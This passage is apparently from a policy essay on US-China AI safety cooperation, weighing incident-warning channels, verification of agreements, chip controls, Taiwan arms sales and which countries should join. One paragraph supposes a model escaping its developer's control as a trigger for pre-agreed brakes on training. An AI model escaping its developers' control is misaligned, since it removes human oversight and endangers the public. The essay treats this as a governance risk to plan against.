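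Xiao (2026) presents a Chinese version of this view in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, which argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. She is deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

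In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) proposes borrowing from disease control instead. The comparison suits software that can copy itself across borders, and a health ministry can report an outbreak without revealing anything about its country's weapons. But governments also hide outbreaks that embarrass them.

Other authors think small steps will take too long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted a full agreement under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, by which they mean AI far more capable than people. The draft would support each country's own efforts to check the other's compliance, so that neither had to rely on an international inspectorate. The best argument for their view is that AI may advance too quickly for small steps. If the length of tasks AI can do doubled every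 four months, it would grow about 90-fold by January 2029, before the sequence above had reached any limits. But urgency alone does not provide the inspectors or votes that an agreement would need, and Trump opposes such limits.

It is also unclear what would make the leading country accept such a deal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost any remote job. China threatens war, and Washington lets Chinese monitors check that American development is moving slowly. China might receive older models or a share of the economic gains. The scenario was set in early 2026 and did not happen, but it illustrates how unequal the burden of inspection could be and how much pressure the leader might need before accepting it.

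In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which she thinks could work without trust. For example, both governments might promise now to stop certain training runs if a model escaped its developer's control. Such a promise is easier to accept because the governments would give up little unless a model escaped. But the country whose model had escaped would have the most reason to deny the escape, so the plan still needs a way to detect cheating.

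The case against any agreement rests partly on that difficulty. Harding doubts that guardrails nobody can verify or enforce will constrain China. This is a strong objection to limits and to a rule on human control of weapons, which outsiders can hardly check. It is a much weaker objection to an incident channel, because Washington would lose little if China failed to send a warning it would not have received without the channel anyway. The main danger is that officials would take China's silence as proof that nothing was wrong.

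Opponents also argue that the United States leads and should not accept limits. Bessent himself calls the lead of American laboratories the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. That is a reason to refuse limits on the laboratories, but an exchange of warnings would not slow them down. The argument also depends on how long the lead lasts. Harding quotes analysts who estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power. He concludes that Washington should not export its best chips. One could also conclude that it should negotiate soon, while it still has something China wants.

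### Chips, trade and Taiwan

Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that in 2024 China saw the AI dialogue as a "cooperation pillar" of the whole relationship, similar to the climate talks, while the United States saw it as a specialised channel for managing risk. If China still sees it that way, it may suspend the AI talks to show displeasure about something else, as it suspended the climate talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

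Taiwan is the most likely cause. The White House has been holding up an arms package for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion, and Trump has called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". Harding wants him to decide on them based only on Taiwan's needs and American law. That would also be better for an AI agreement, because if Trump delayed the arms to keep the AI dialogue going, Beijing would learn that it could threaten the dialogue whenever another sale came up.

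Chips are harder to separate from AI, since they determine how quickly each country can build stronger systems. Harding rejects any deal that sends more advanced chips to China or weakens existing controls. Washington does not need such a deal to secure agreement on warnings and test methods, because both countries benefit directly from them. But China would have little reason to accept limits that kept it permanently behind, and would probably ask for chips, access to models or money in return. If Washington refused, it should not expect China to accept the limits.

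The text on incident warnings could therefore say that neither side will suspend the warning channel over a dispute on another subject. No court would enforce this, but a government that closed the channel over such a dispute would be breaking a written promise. Negotiators could leave bargaining over chips and trade to the talks on limits.

### Whether other countries should join

Both governments are already gathering partners. On 15 November the State Department announced that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, including from theft and smuggling. A Chinese spokeswoman responded that Beijing opposes closed and exclusive groupings. Asia Times (2026) reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly poorer ones, at a conference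 in Shanghai in July. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva the same summer and invited all 193 members, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

Two countries are enough for a warning channel, and a larger group would need longer to agree on what an incident is. Washington and Beijing could publish their definitions and message formats so that others could copy them. Britain, whose institute has tested many leading models, might be useful to include early in the exchange of testing practice, though Beijing would probably want to bring in a partner of its own.

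Limits on AI training would eventually need more members than the United States and China. If only those two restricted training, a company could move the work to a data centre in the Gulf or South-East Asia. South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands make chips or the machines that produce them, and Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, although Beijing would object to Taiwan signing as a government. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would start with an executive council of the United States and China and later admit other states with significant power over AI development, but keep the council small enough to act quickly. Starting with two members seems right. In February 2026 Washington let New START, its nuclear arms treaty with Russia, expire partly because China was not a member, and while it waited for a larger treaty, no agreement limited the strategic arsenals of any of the three countries.
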